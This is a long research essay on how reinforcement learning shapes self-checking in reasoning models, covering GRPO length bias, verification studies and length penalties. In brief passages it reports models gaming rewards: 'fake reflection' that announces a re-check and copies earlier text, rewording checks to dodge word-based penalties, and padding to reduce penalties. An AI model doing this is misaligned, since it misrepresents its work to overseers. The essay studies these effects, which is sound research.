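DeepSeek treats the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example with eight responses, each token of a wrong response contributes −1.73/1,000 if the response has 1,000 tokens, but only −1.73/4,000 if it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one. Among right responses, the division favours short ones.

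Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. A question with seven correct responses out of eight can push a phrase 66% as hard as one with four correct responses when this division is used, compared with 44% when it is removed.

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. Implementations of other algorithms may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues examined five open implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

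"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that Dr. GRPO reduces overthinking. That is true of long, failed attempts, but GRPO's length bias is a poor explanation for idle checks after right answers. Suppose a group has six right responses and two wrong ones, and half of each continue with a check that makes them 4,000 tokens long and changes nothing. The advantages of the four responses with a check add up to zero (3 × 0.577 − 1.732), and dividing by 4,000 leaves the sum at zero. The length bias can make a check more common only if the check occurs more often in responses that are going wrong.

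A bias towards long wrong responses and short right ones also doesn't fully explain the length of R1-Zero's responses. It should have made wrong responses grow more than right ones, but both were about eight times as long as the base model's. However, the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder than those the base model got wrong, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

### Teaching checks with wrong answers

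If training can only amplify existing behaviour, adding checks before training starts should change the outcome. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two base models with 3 billion parameters, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2, started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning procedure, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen already checked results and abandoned failing approaches before this training, while Llama rarely did either.

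Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours, such as checking or *backtracking* (giving up on an approach that fails). When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces that were empty or contained only placeholder tokens of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so the improvement did not come from longer output alone.

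The most surprising result was that traces with the right behaviours but wrong final answers worked as well as traces with right answers. The preparation therefore didn't depend on correct final answers, but it may still have depended on accurate checks, which a failed Countdown attempt can contain. For example, a trace can include the calculation 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43 and the correct verdict "too high" even if it never reaches the solution. Testing whether accurate checks matter, or whether the form of checking is enough, would require traces with false verdicts, such as "43, which matches the target".

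When the traces used to prepare the model combined four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Yet each of the weakened behaviours persisted when the traces combined it only with backtracking. Perhaps it was useful as long as the model had nothing better, or perhaps it persisted because it appeared alongside backtracking in successful attempts.

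Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. It kept the comparison with the target and dropped the words, which is the opposite of what happens in ritual verification. Countdown makes this easy, because a single calculation shows whether an attempt has succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues also used PPO, which estimates a separate advantage for each token. Checking still became more common in Qwen, so equal credit for all tokens can't be the only reason models learn to check.

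### Copying the form of a trace

Distilled models can learn to check their work without reward, because they learn to predict the teacher's text. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) altered the teacher's traces to see which features the student needs. A student trained on traces with wrong answers was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on traces with right answers. Removing words typical of reasoning also made little difference. Shuffling or deleting steps broke the logical order of the trace and lowered accuracy significantly.

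The paper concludes that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps has minimal impact. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the result on wrong answers supports, because a long trace with a wrong answer may still consist mostly of correct steps. But the result means that a student can benefit from traces whose checks failed to prevent a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning models on traces with more reflections mainly improved the models' first answers. In both cases, a developer looking only at accuracy would have good reason to keep traces full of checks, and the student would also learn to write the checks.

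### Better answers without better reasoning

An outcome reward might still make models rely more on what they write, if written reasoning is the best way to get the answer right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 tasks, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They cut each trace after every token and measured the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its final answer after reading only the first k of the T tokens. They then compared it with the probability $p_T$ after the full trace:

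$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The average is called the *causal importance of reasoning*, and a low value means that the answer was already settled near the start of the trace.

Their other measure, the *sufficiency of reasoning*, tests whether the trace gives a reader enough to answer without seeing the question. They removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

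After training with an outcome reward, causal importance had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and the model often improved on such tasks without using its trace. To confirm this, Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, this copy did about as well as the one that reasoned or slightly better, averaging 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the copy that reasoned did 18 points better.

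These results do not concern checks specifically, and the small models in the study wrote much simpler traces than a reasoning model does. The results also do not show that outcome rewards generally make reasoning irrelevant, since causal importance did not fall on 21 of the tasks. It rose on some of them, including Countdown, the game in which Gandhi and colleagues saw checking spread. But when a model has settled on its answer before the trace begins, a check in the trace is unlikely to change that answer, and an outcome reward does nothing to remove the useless text.

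Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, they first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 traces, causal importance after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding one of the two measures to the reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same, so a model can earn the same outcome reward whether or not it uses its reasoning.

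### What happens to the verdicts

We can tell whether training improves the checks only if we know which steps are right. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* studies very small models (1 to 16 million parameters) on whole-number multiplication and Sudoku, where each step can be labeled right or wrong. The model proposes a step, then writes a verdict on it. If the verdict is negative, the model discards the step and tries again. The models first learned from correct labels how to give verdicts, then trained with GRPO and an outcome reward.

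The paper proves a theorem about when such checks help. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Among the steps that pass the check, the share of right ones is

$$\frac{\mu(1-f)}{\mu(1-f) + (1-\mu)(1-d)}$$

In a simplified problem where each of n steps must be right, accuracy without checks is $\mu^n$, where $\mu$ is the chance that a step is right. With checks, accuracy is the share of accepted steps that are right, raised to the power of n. Checking therefore helps exactly when d, the share of wrong steps rejected, is greater than f, the share of right steps rejected. The paper writes this condition as $e_- + e_+ \le 1$, where $e_-$ is the false-alarm rate f and $e_+$ is the share of wrong steps accepted, $1 - d$. When the sum is exactly 1, checking doesn't change accuracy.

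Even a weak check can help under this condition. With μ = 0.8 and ten steps, accuracy without checks is 10.7%. A check that rejects half of the wrong steps and 30% of the right ones raises accuracy to 19.3%, but requires about 15 attempted steps instead of ten. If the check rejected 30% of all steps at random, accuracy would stay at 10.7%.

The theorem is more favourable to checking than the earlier formula for Δ, where a false alarm could spoil a right answer. The theorem assumes that a false alarm only leads to another attempt, and that the model has unlimited attempts, each as likely to succeed as the last. If a rejected attempt suggests that the step is hard for the model, the limit on false alarms becomes stricter.

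During actual training the number of attempts is limited, and this changed how the models judged their work. The table shows results for multiplication problems in which the larger number has six to eight digits. A simple verdict is one label for the whole step, and a detailed one has a label for each part. "Before" and "after" refer to reinforcement learning:

| Model | Verdict | Wrong steps detected, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Accuracy without checks, before → after | Accuracy with checks, before → after |
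|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | simple | 97.6% → 44.5% | 23.6% → 1.8% | 56.9% → 73.6% | 62.2% → 77.0% |
| 4 million | detailed | 96.7% → 75.8% | 25.1% → 5.0% | 43.4% → 63.0% | 47.6% → 64.3% |
| 16 million | simple | 98.6% → 90.7% | 13.9% → 1.1% | 65.2% → 75.2% | 76.7% → 81.1% |
| 16 million | detailed | 97.5% → 74.8% | 7.0% → 3.1% | 65.9% → 76.3% | 76.4% → 77.8% |

All four models became more accurate and more lenient, rejecting fewer right steps but accepting more wrong ones. This trade-off appeared in both tasks. In 25 cases the share of right steps rejected fell by more than five points, and in 20 of those the share of wrong steps accepted rose.

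According to the paper, a false alarm uses up one of the limited attempts, so training reduces false alarms even if the model misses more errors as a result. A model can do this by approving steps more readily, without learning anything new about which steps are wrong. The steps also improved. In the 4-million-parameter model with simple verdicts, the share of correct steps rose from 77.6% to 89.9%, so a lenient check had fewer errors to miss.

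This could plausibly lead to ritual verification, since a model that keeps moving in this direction will eventually approve everything. None of the four models got that far. The 16-million-parameter model with simple verdicts arguably became a better checker, because its balanced accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.8%. The smaller model with simple verdicts became less accurate, with its balanced accuracy falling from 87.0% to 71.4%.

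The checks also contributed less to accuracy after training. In the first row, they added 5.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.4 points after it. In the last row, their contribution fell from 10.5 points to 1.5. Most of the improvement came from better steps. Similarly, most of the improvement in the larger models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning came from better first answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

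Learning to check can also improve a model's answers when it doesn't check them. Before any reinforcement learning, the 4-million-parameter model solved 37.3% of these problems. After it had learned to give simple verdicts, it solved 56.9% with the checks switched off. The 16-million-parameter model did not improve in this way. Still, checking and accuracy can evidently rise together even when the checks in a particular response have no effect.

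### Does training drop checks that don't help?

In another version of the experiment, the small models could leave out the verdict. The researchers also controlled the quality of the verdicts by replacing each one the model wrote with a correct one, then adding errors at a fixed rate. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps after 25 rounds of training, but it had stopped checking altogether when the false-alarm rate was 40% and the detection rate was the same.

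According to the theorem, both checks should help if the model has unlimited attempts. Training kept the one that was worth using under a limited budget and eliminated the other. This is the strongest evidence here that an outcome reward can select checks for their usefulness. Training also made the 4-million-parameter model check more often when its steps were sampled with more randomness. The paper's explanation is that rejecting a step helps only if the model is likely to generate a better one.

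In these small models, however, the program always discards a step that a check rejects, so a bad check quickly lowers the reward. In a language model, "let me double-check" followed by "Yes, that matches" may change nothing, and if the response stays within its token limit, the reward is then the same with or without it. The experiment shows that training can remove harmful checks, but it did not include a check that approves everything. Such a check would use only a few tokens, so training might not remove it.

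Real checking would be the better explanation if the detection rate rose during training while the false-alarm rate stayed the same or fell. Higher accuracy would not be enough evidence, since accuracy also rises when the model makes fewer initial errors. It would also help to know whether checks spread mainly on questions where they correct something. If researchers removed the responses with a successful correction from each group and training no longer reinforced "let me double-check", the corrections would be responsible for the habit.

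A more decisive experiment would train two copies of a model, one rewarded for its final answer, as usual, and the other for its first candidate answer. In the second copy, correcting the first answer in a later check would not increase the reward. If such checks became equally common in both copies, corrections could not be the reason. If they became more common only in the first copy, that would be good evidence that training produces them because they correct answers.

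## What do length penalties remove?

Under an outcome reward, an idle check costs a model nothing as long as the response stays within its token limit. Many developers therefore add a *length penalty*, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. In the simplest version, the reward for a response of L tokens is

$$R = \text{correct} - \beta L$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is the penalty per token. If a passage of T tokens raises the chance of a right answer by Δ, including it changes the expected reward by Δ − βT. Any passage, whether a check or a line of algebra, therefore raises the expected reward only if Δ is greater than βT.

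A length penalty is the same for passages of equal length, whatever they contribute to the answer. It should remove unnecessary checks first, because losing them doesn't reduce accuracy. Once they are gone, it starts to remove reasoning that the model needs.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows that a length penalty can reduce accuracy when there is little idle text to remove. Its Llama-3.2-1B model initially averaged only 78 tokens on GSM8K problems. After 50 training steps with a penalty of 0.005 per token, it averaged 29 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, which is accuracy minus the length penalty, still rose from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.147), because using 49 fewer tokens raised it by more than the loss of 18 points of accuracy lowered it.

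### How the designs differ

Suppose a model gives four right answers to the same question, in responses of 400, 600, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The limits in this table are invented, and training would multiply each penalty by a weight λ before subtracting it from the reward:

| Design | Penalty | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off at 1,500 tokens | 1 above the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
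| Soft penalty from 800 to 2,400 tokens | (L − 800)/1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Normalised within the group | (L − min)/(max − min) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Target length of 800 tokens | (L − 800)/800 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

A hard cut-off ends the response at the limit, so the model gets no reward if it has not answered by then. A soft penalty starts a little before the limit and grows as the response approaches it.

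*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which compares several designs, attributes the group-normalised penalty to the Kimi k1.5 model. That penalty compares each response's length with the shortest and longest in its group, and the table uses the simplest formula for this. With λ = 0.5, the four rewards are 1, 0.94, 0.81 and 0.5, and GRPO's group-relative advantages are +0.97, +0.65, 0 and −1.62. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be zero, so length becomes the only training signal on a question that the model always gets right.

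Lowering λ barely weakens that signal. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APR* that GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels λ when every response in the group is right. A λ of 0.05 would give the same four advantages. They train with DAPO, a related algorithm that discards groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong. λ then has an effect again, but training loses the easy questions on which idle checks matter most.

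A target length can adapt to the question. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of the correct responses in the group, which is 800 tokens in the example. The ShorterBetter method uses the length of the shortest correct response, which would be 400 tokens. Hard questions usually need longer solutions, so either target rises with difficulty.

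Other methods weaken the penalty itself on hard questions. Chang and colleagues give ALP and Laser as examples, which measure difficulty by the share of correct responses in the group. A simple version multiplies the penalty by that share, so a question solved in one of eight attempts gets an eighth of the full penalty.

Developers must also decide whether to apply the length penalty to wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that penalising length only in correct answers can make training more stable, and calls the reason an open question. One possible reason is that when every response in a group is wrong, a length penalty favours the shortest one, so the model may learn to give up early.

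### Equal lengths can hide different checks

Every design in the table gives the same reward to two correct responses of 1,000 tokens, regardless of what their checks did. In one, the model might state the right answer after 500 tokens and use the remaining 500 to confirm it. In the other, it might state a wrong answer after 500 tokens, then find and fix the error.

Over many responses, the accuracy term should preserve checks that fix errors often enough to outweigh the length penalty. Suppose a check takes 300 tokens, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer is worth 1, and two checks in 100 correct an answer. The average check then adds 0.03 in penalty but only 0.02 in accuracy reward, so training should remove it. To keep the two useful checks and drop the other 98, the model needs some sign of which answers are doubtful.

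Length is a poor substitute for such a sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, labelled the places where Qwen3-8B reconsidered or retracted its reasoning in 6,000 AIME traces. Early, isolated repairs were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. A filter based on bursts of serious backtracking beat a fixed length limit in the early and middle parts of a trace. For finished traces, though, a moderate length limit was hard to beat, so length carries some information.

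*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between response length and correctness during training under two kinds of length penalty. Shorter responses were more often correct at first, but the correlation weakened as training continued. Stronger penalties also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. These results fit the idea that a penalty first removes text that contributes little to accuracy, then text that contributes more.

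### Which text goes first?

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what length penalties remove. They find the first sentence in a trace that states the model's final answer, and call everything after it the *answer-stable tail*. To find that sentence, their program looks for a matching answer in sentences that contain a concluding word, such as "therefore", or come just before a sentence with a word such as "check" or "wait".

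Across six problem sets, the tail made up 39.8% of the trace when a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. The model evidently went over its wrong answers at about the same length as its right ones, without changing them.

They also measured the tail in released models that other groups had trained with penalties on the whole response. Multiplying the average length of a trace by the average share of the tail gives rough token counts. These are for MATH500 and models based on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

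| Model | What the training penalises | Before the answer | Tail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | nothing | 1,304 | 1,080 | 86.7% |
| TrainingEfficient | length relative to the group | 1,133 (−13%) | 608 (−44%) | 89.1% |
| L1-Max | exceeding a length set in the prompt | 1,064 (−18%) | 672 (−38%) | 90.2% |
| Laser-DE | length, adjusted for difficulty | 950 (−27%) | 297 (−73%) | 91.5% |
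| ShorterBetter | distance from the shortest right response | 947 (−27%) | 143 (−87%) | 82.6% |
| DLER | exceeding a hard limit | 814 (−38%) | 314 (−71%) | 91.8% |
| APR | the tail only | 873 (−33%) | 271 (−75%) | 90.3% |

All five whole-response methods cut a larger share of the tail than of the text before it. They also removed more tokens from the tail, although it was shorter to begin with. So a length penalty on the whole response mostly removes text that comes after the answer, even though it has no information about where the answer is.

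Chang and colleagues argue that such penalties are too coarse to remove this redundancy effectively. Their method, APR, leaves the smallest tail among the 1.5-billion-parameter models they compare (14.2% of the trace, against 20.2% to 27.8%). But at 7 billion parameters, Laser-DE's tail takes up about the same share as APR's on MATH500, and ShorterBetter's is smaller.

The accuracy column makes the penalties look better than they are, because the evaluation stopped every response at 8,192 tokens and the base model often reached that limit before finishing. With this limit, Chang and colleagues report AIME 2024 scores of 44.8% for the penalised model L1-Max and 37.7% for the base model. Li and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and report 44.5% for L1-Max and 52.3% for the base model. L1-Max scores nearly the same in both studies, but the base model goes from seven points behind it to eight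 points ahead.

ShorterBetter lost accuracy even though the limit favoured it. It wrote about as much as Laser-DE before the answer and half as much after it, yet scored nine points lower. The last 150 tokens of checking may have been useful, but the two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

### Charging only for text after the answer

To protect the working that leads to an answer, APR charges only for the tail, and only when the final answer is right:

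$$R = \text{correct}\times(1-\beta L_{\text{tail}})$$

The tail averaged about 1,400 tokens at the start of training. With β = 0.0002, a correct response with a tail of that length earns 0.72 instead of 1.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* uses a similar term. Let $L_{\text{first}}$ be the number of tokens up to the first right answer. If the final answer is right, the penalty is

$$\frac{L-L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

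The penalty is measured as a share of the response, so a 500-token check incurs a penalty of 0.5 after a 500-token solution but only 0.05 after one of 9,500 tokens. Checking is therefore penalized most heavily on problems the model solves quickly. A model could also lower the penalty by padding its solution, or avoid it by not stating its answer until it has finished checking.

Both rewards leave corrections free. If the model first states a wrong answer and a check leads it to the right one, the penalised text begins only after the correction. Of course, the model doesn't know in advance which kind of check it is making. Let p be the chance that its current answer is wrong and s the share of wrong answers that the check repairs. If the check never spoils a right answer, it changes the expected reward under APR by

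$$p\,s-(1-p)\,\beta T$$

With s = 0.3, T = 300 and β = 0.0002, checking is worthwhile when p is above 1/6. A model that cannot estimate p will tend to keep all its checks or drop them all.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* tested its penalty against others on Qwen3-8B. Its full method first fine-tunes the model, either on the shortest right response to each problem or on traces without the usual closing summary. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

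| Penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 93.6%, 4,837 | 68.5%, 17,402 | 69.9%, 8,298 |
| Hard limit at 8,000 tokens | 93.8%, 3,369 | 61.9%, 12,758 | 68.6%, 6,337 |
| Soft penalty from 8,000 to 10,000 tokens | 93.4%, 3,129 | 58.9%, 11,944 | 67.6%, 5,954 |
| Normalised within the group | 92.2%, 1,734 | 50.2%, 7,475 | 64.8%, 4,583 |
| After the first right answer | 94.0%, 3,098 | 63.9%, 13,017 | 69.0%, 6,349 |
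| After the first right answer, no summary | 93.8%, 2,403 | 62.4%, 11,965 | 68.7%, 5,925 |

The group-normalised penalty cut length by 64% on MATH-500 and by 57% on AIME 2025. It lowered the score by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and by 18.3 points on AIME. The model could drop plenty of text on MATH-500 with little effect on its score, but much less on AIME.

Without the fine-tuning stage, aiming the penalty at the text after the answer made little difference. Average accuracy was 68.8% with 6,303 tokens, compared with 68.6% and 6,337 for the plain hard limit. The paper's claim of a better trade-off therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning, including the removal of summaries that added nothing.

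#### Did the models check less, or catch less?

The paper also estimated checking by counting how often the right answer appeared in each trace. It calls this count a "coarse proxy", since a model can repeat an answer without checking it. The count fell on MATH-500 and both AIME sets. It was still higher on harder MATH-500 problems, as it would be if the model had become more selective. On one AIME problem, the base model made seven unnecessary checks after reaching 116, and the version trained without summaries made none.

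Chang and colleagues count only the tokens in the tail, which may also include restatements. Neither paper reports how many wrong first answers the models corrected before and after training, so we can't tell whether the trained models also caught fewer errors. On MATH500, the first and final answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model agreed in 95.8% of responses, so there were few late corrections to lose. The losses on AIME 2025 are more worrying, because they could include corrections that the trained models no longer made.

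### A different price for each step

Li and colleagues try to charge each step according to its contribution. They split a trace into at most 25 steps of roughly 350 tokens and measure the log-probability that the model gives the right answer after each one. If $g_k$ is the increase during step k, the step's share of the length penalty is

$$w_k \propto \exp(-g_k/\tau)$$

where τ controls how strongly the shares differ. Suppose a response is twice the target length, which gives a total penalty of 1 when λ = 1. If it has two steps, with gains of 2 and 0, and τ = 1, the first step carries 0.12 of the penalty and the second 0.88. A separate reward goes to steps that raise the log-probability above its previous best.

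An idle check has a gain near zero and receives most of the penalty, while a check that fixes an error should have a large gain. The setup for a long calculation may also have no immediate gain. The method partly allows for this by giving each token credit for the steps that follow it. But the steps are long enough that a two-line check usually gets the same penalty as the algebra around it.

The paper compares several versions on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Average accuracy and length cover five mathematics sets:

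| Training | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.4% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole response | 79.5% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 85.7% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 86.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Step rewards, penalty weighted by step | 86.5% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The whole-response penalty cut average length by more than 56% and lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.9 points. Losing corrections made after the first answer probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Chang and colleagues found that such corrections could have affected only about 4% of the same base model's responses, and some of those changes probably made the answer worse. The penalty probably also damaged some of the reasoning before the first answer. Average accuracy still rose slightly because the model improved on harder test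 sets.

On MATH-500, the full method wrote almost the same number of tokens as the whole-response penalty (1,597 against 1,534) but scored seven points higher. Most of this advantage seems to come from the step rewards rather than from the choice of which tokens to penalize. With those rewards in place, weighting the penalty gave the same average accuracy as spreading it evenly, but reduced average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens.

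These figures, too, count tokens and right answers. They don't show how many checks disappeared or whether the model still caught its errors.

Comparing shortened versions of one trace shows more directly whether the later text was needed. Yue and colleagues describe S-GRPO, which makes the model answer at several points in the same trace and gives the highest reward to the earliest right answer. If the model is wrong at the third point and right at the fifth, the text in between was useful.

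*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) instead penalizes reflection and total length separately. The two penalty weights add up to a constant, and the split between them depends on the problem's complexity. This penalizes checking more directly, but if the measure of reflection relies on words such as "wait", a model could lower the penalty by rewording its checks, which models did when researchers banned those words.

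### A token limit can act as a penalty

In Li and colleagues' experiment, responses became 41% shorter even without a length penalty. The training limit of 12,000 tokens may have contributed by cutting off longer responses.

*Budget Internalization* studies this effect in three small models released in 2026. After training on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B beat its base model on AIME by 34.8 percentage points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. Both figures are averages over three training runs. At the larger limit, the base model wrote 27,300 tokens on average and the trained model wrote 5,000.

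Further runs with a training limit of 8,000 tokens varied one condition at a time. The columns give AIME accuracy at different evaluation limits:

| Training | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Soft penalty near the limit | 27.2% | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
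| Forced answer at the limit | 0.1% | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 2.8% | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |

The soft penalty, which grew from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens, made the loss at 64,000 tokens worse. When the program forced an answer at the limit during training, the loss nearly disappeared, and so did the gain at 8,000 tokens. None of the variants kept both the full gain and the base model's ability to use more tokens.

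On AIME, then, the limit removed much more than useless checks, because the removed text had helped the base model solve problems. On GPQA-Diamond, however, training with the 8,000-token limit cut the average length from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens and lowered the score by only 2.2 points. On a set of programming tasks, it cut the average length from 38,320 to 8,310 tokens and lowered the score by only 1.0 point. Most of the text removed in these two cases must have been unnecessary.

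Part of the gain at low limits came from finishing before the tokens ran out. With about 4,100 tokens, the base model got 4.0% right on GPQA-Diamond, but 60.3% when a program cut off its reasoning and made it answer. On AIME, forcing an answer this way raised accuracy only from 0.6% to 9.4%, so there the trained model had also learned to find answers in fewer steps.

#### Why "Wait" did not bring the accuracy back

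If the trained model had only learned to stop early, making it continue might have restored its accuracy. The researchers tried this with budget forcing, appending "Wait" up to four times with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy didn't change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on the programming tasks.

The paper concludes that training had compressed the reasoning itself. That is plausible, but the extensions added only about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem, while the base model wrote about 22,000 more than the trained one. The test shows that "Wait" did not make this model return to long reasoning, but not what the model could have done with another 20,000 tokens of substantive reasoning.

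Training on short responses does not have to cause this loss. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on its own correct responses that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, it scored 83.0% on AIME with a 64,000-token limit. When they instead used longer traces cut off at 4,096 tokens and completed with a forced correct answer, it scored 40.4%. Examples in both sets were about equally short, but only the second set taught the model to break off its reasoning.

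### Effort settings and adaptive reasoning

Some models released in 2026 let the user choose how much they reason. *Budget Internalization* cites Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as examples, and suggests that this setting might avoid the loss by making a short budget one of several training conditions. The model could then learn to be brief when asked and still practise long solutions at other times.

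Stating a token budget is not enough on its own to shorten reasoning much. When the base Qwen3.5-4B model was told it had 4,000 tokens, although the real limit was 64,000, its average length on AIME fell only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens, with no change in accuracy. A version trained with the same instruction averaged 2,500 tokens with the instruction and 5,600 without it, but the instruction also lowered its accuracy from 52.2% to 38.3%.

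Like a length penalty, a low effort setting can shorten a trace by removing idle checks or useful work. Planting errors in traces at both high and low effort could show which it removes.

AdaptThink, an adaptive reasoning method that Li and colleagues tested, trains a model to decide whether to write a reasoning trace at all. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it cut average length on MATH-500 by 51%, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.8%. On AIME 2025, it cut length by only 14%, and accuracy stayed at 37.5%. The reduction was larger on MATH-500, the easier set, where the other experiments also showed the most unnecessary text.

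## Can a rewarded habit also be real error detection?

An outcome reward strengthens "let me double-check" whenever the phrase is more common in right responses than in wrong ones, whatever the check itself did. The checks can still be real error detection, because every learned skill has a similar history. A child who gets good marks for correct sums learns to carry the one because carrying went along with good marks, and the carrying is still real arithmetic. We can judge a check from its training history only if we know why it went along with success.

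### Selection of a phrase and selection for a comparison

Biologists face the same problem when a trait spreads through a population, since it may have helped its owners or merely come along with another trait that did. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, restates a distinction from his book *The Nature of Selection* (1984):

- There is *selection for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.
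- There is *selection of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average than organisms that lack it, for whatever reason.

The book illustrates this with a toy that belonged to Sober's son, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the child shakes the cylinder, the balls inside drop as far as their size allows, and only the smallest, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but selection for small size, because colour doesn't affect how far a ball falls.

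The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a theory of natural selection could make this distinction when two traits always occur together. Sober replies that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, so the way the toy works determines which trait is selected for. The toy sorts balls by size, so a large green ball would stay at the top and a small red one would fall to the bottom.

In training, the outcome reward takes the place of the discs. The words "let me check" cannot correct an answer on their own, but a comparison between a new result and the old one can, by exposing an error. Take 100 invented responses in which a comparison raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80% and the phrase makes no difference:

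| Response contains | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase and comparison | 45 | 36 |
| Phrase only | 5 | 3 |
| Comparison only | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 45 | 27 |

Responses with the phrase are right 78% of the time, and responses without it 62%. Training therefore favours the phrase, although all the benefit comes from the comparison that follows it. If the phrase later leads to a comparison only half the time, responses with it are still right 70% of the time, so training continues to favour it. Training would also favour making a comparison after the phrase over continuing without one, but only on problems where comparing changes some answers.

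The toy is misleading in one respect. Being green doesn't make a ball small, but writing "let me check" can make a comparison more likely, because each token depends on the text before it. When it does, the phrase indirectly causes right answers, so there is selection for the phrase as well as for the comparison. It may also be that neither one helps produce right answers. If right responses contain more checking only because they are neater or finish in time, there is selection of both the phrase and the comparison, but no selection for either.

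The answer can also vary with the problem. Sober points out that it makes no sense to ask whether being small is better than being big without specifying the environment. Similarly, training could select for comparisons on problems where the model makes slips, but not on sums it always gets right.

In finished models, the phrase and the comparison can each occur without the other. When Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng banned "wait" and similar words, a model still found its error about the sister's apples, so it could compare without the phrase. In Wu's "fake reflection", a model announces a re-check and then copies its earlier text. To establish whether training selected for the phrase or the comparison, researchers would have to separate the two during training and see which earns more reward.

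### The superstitious pigeon

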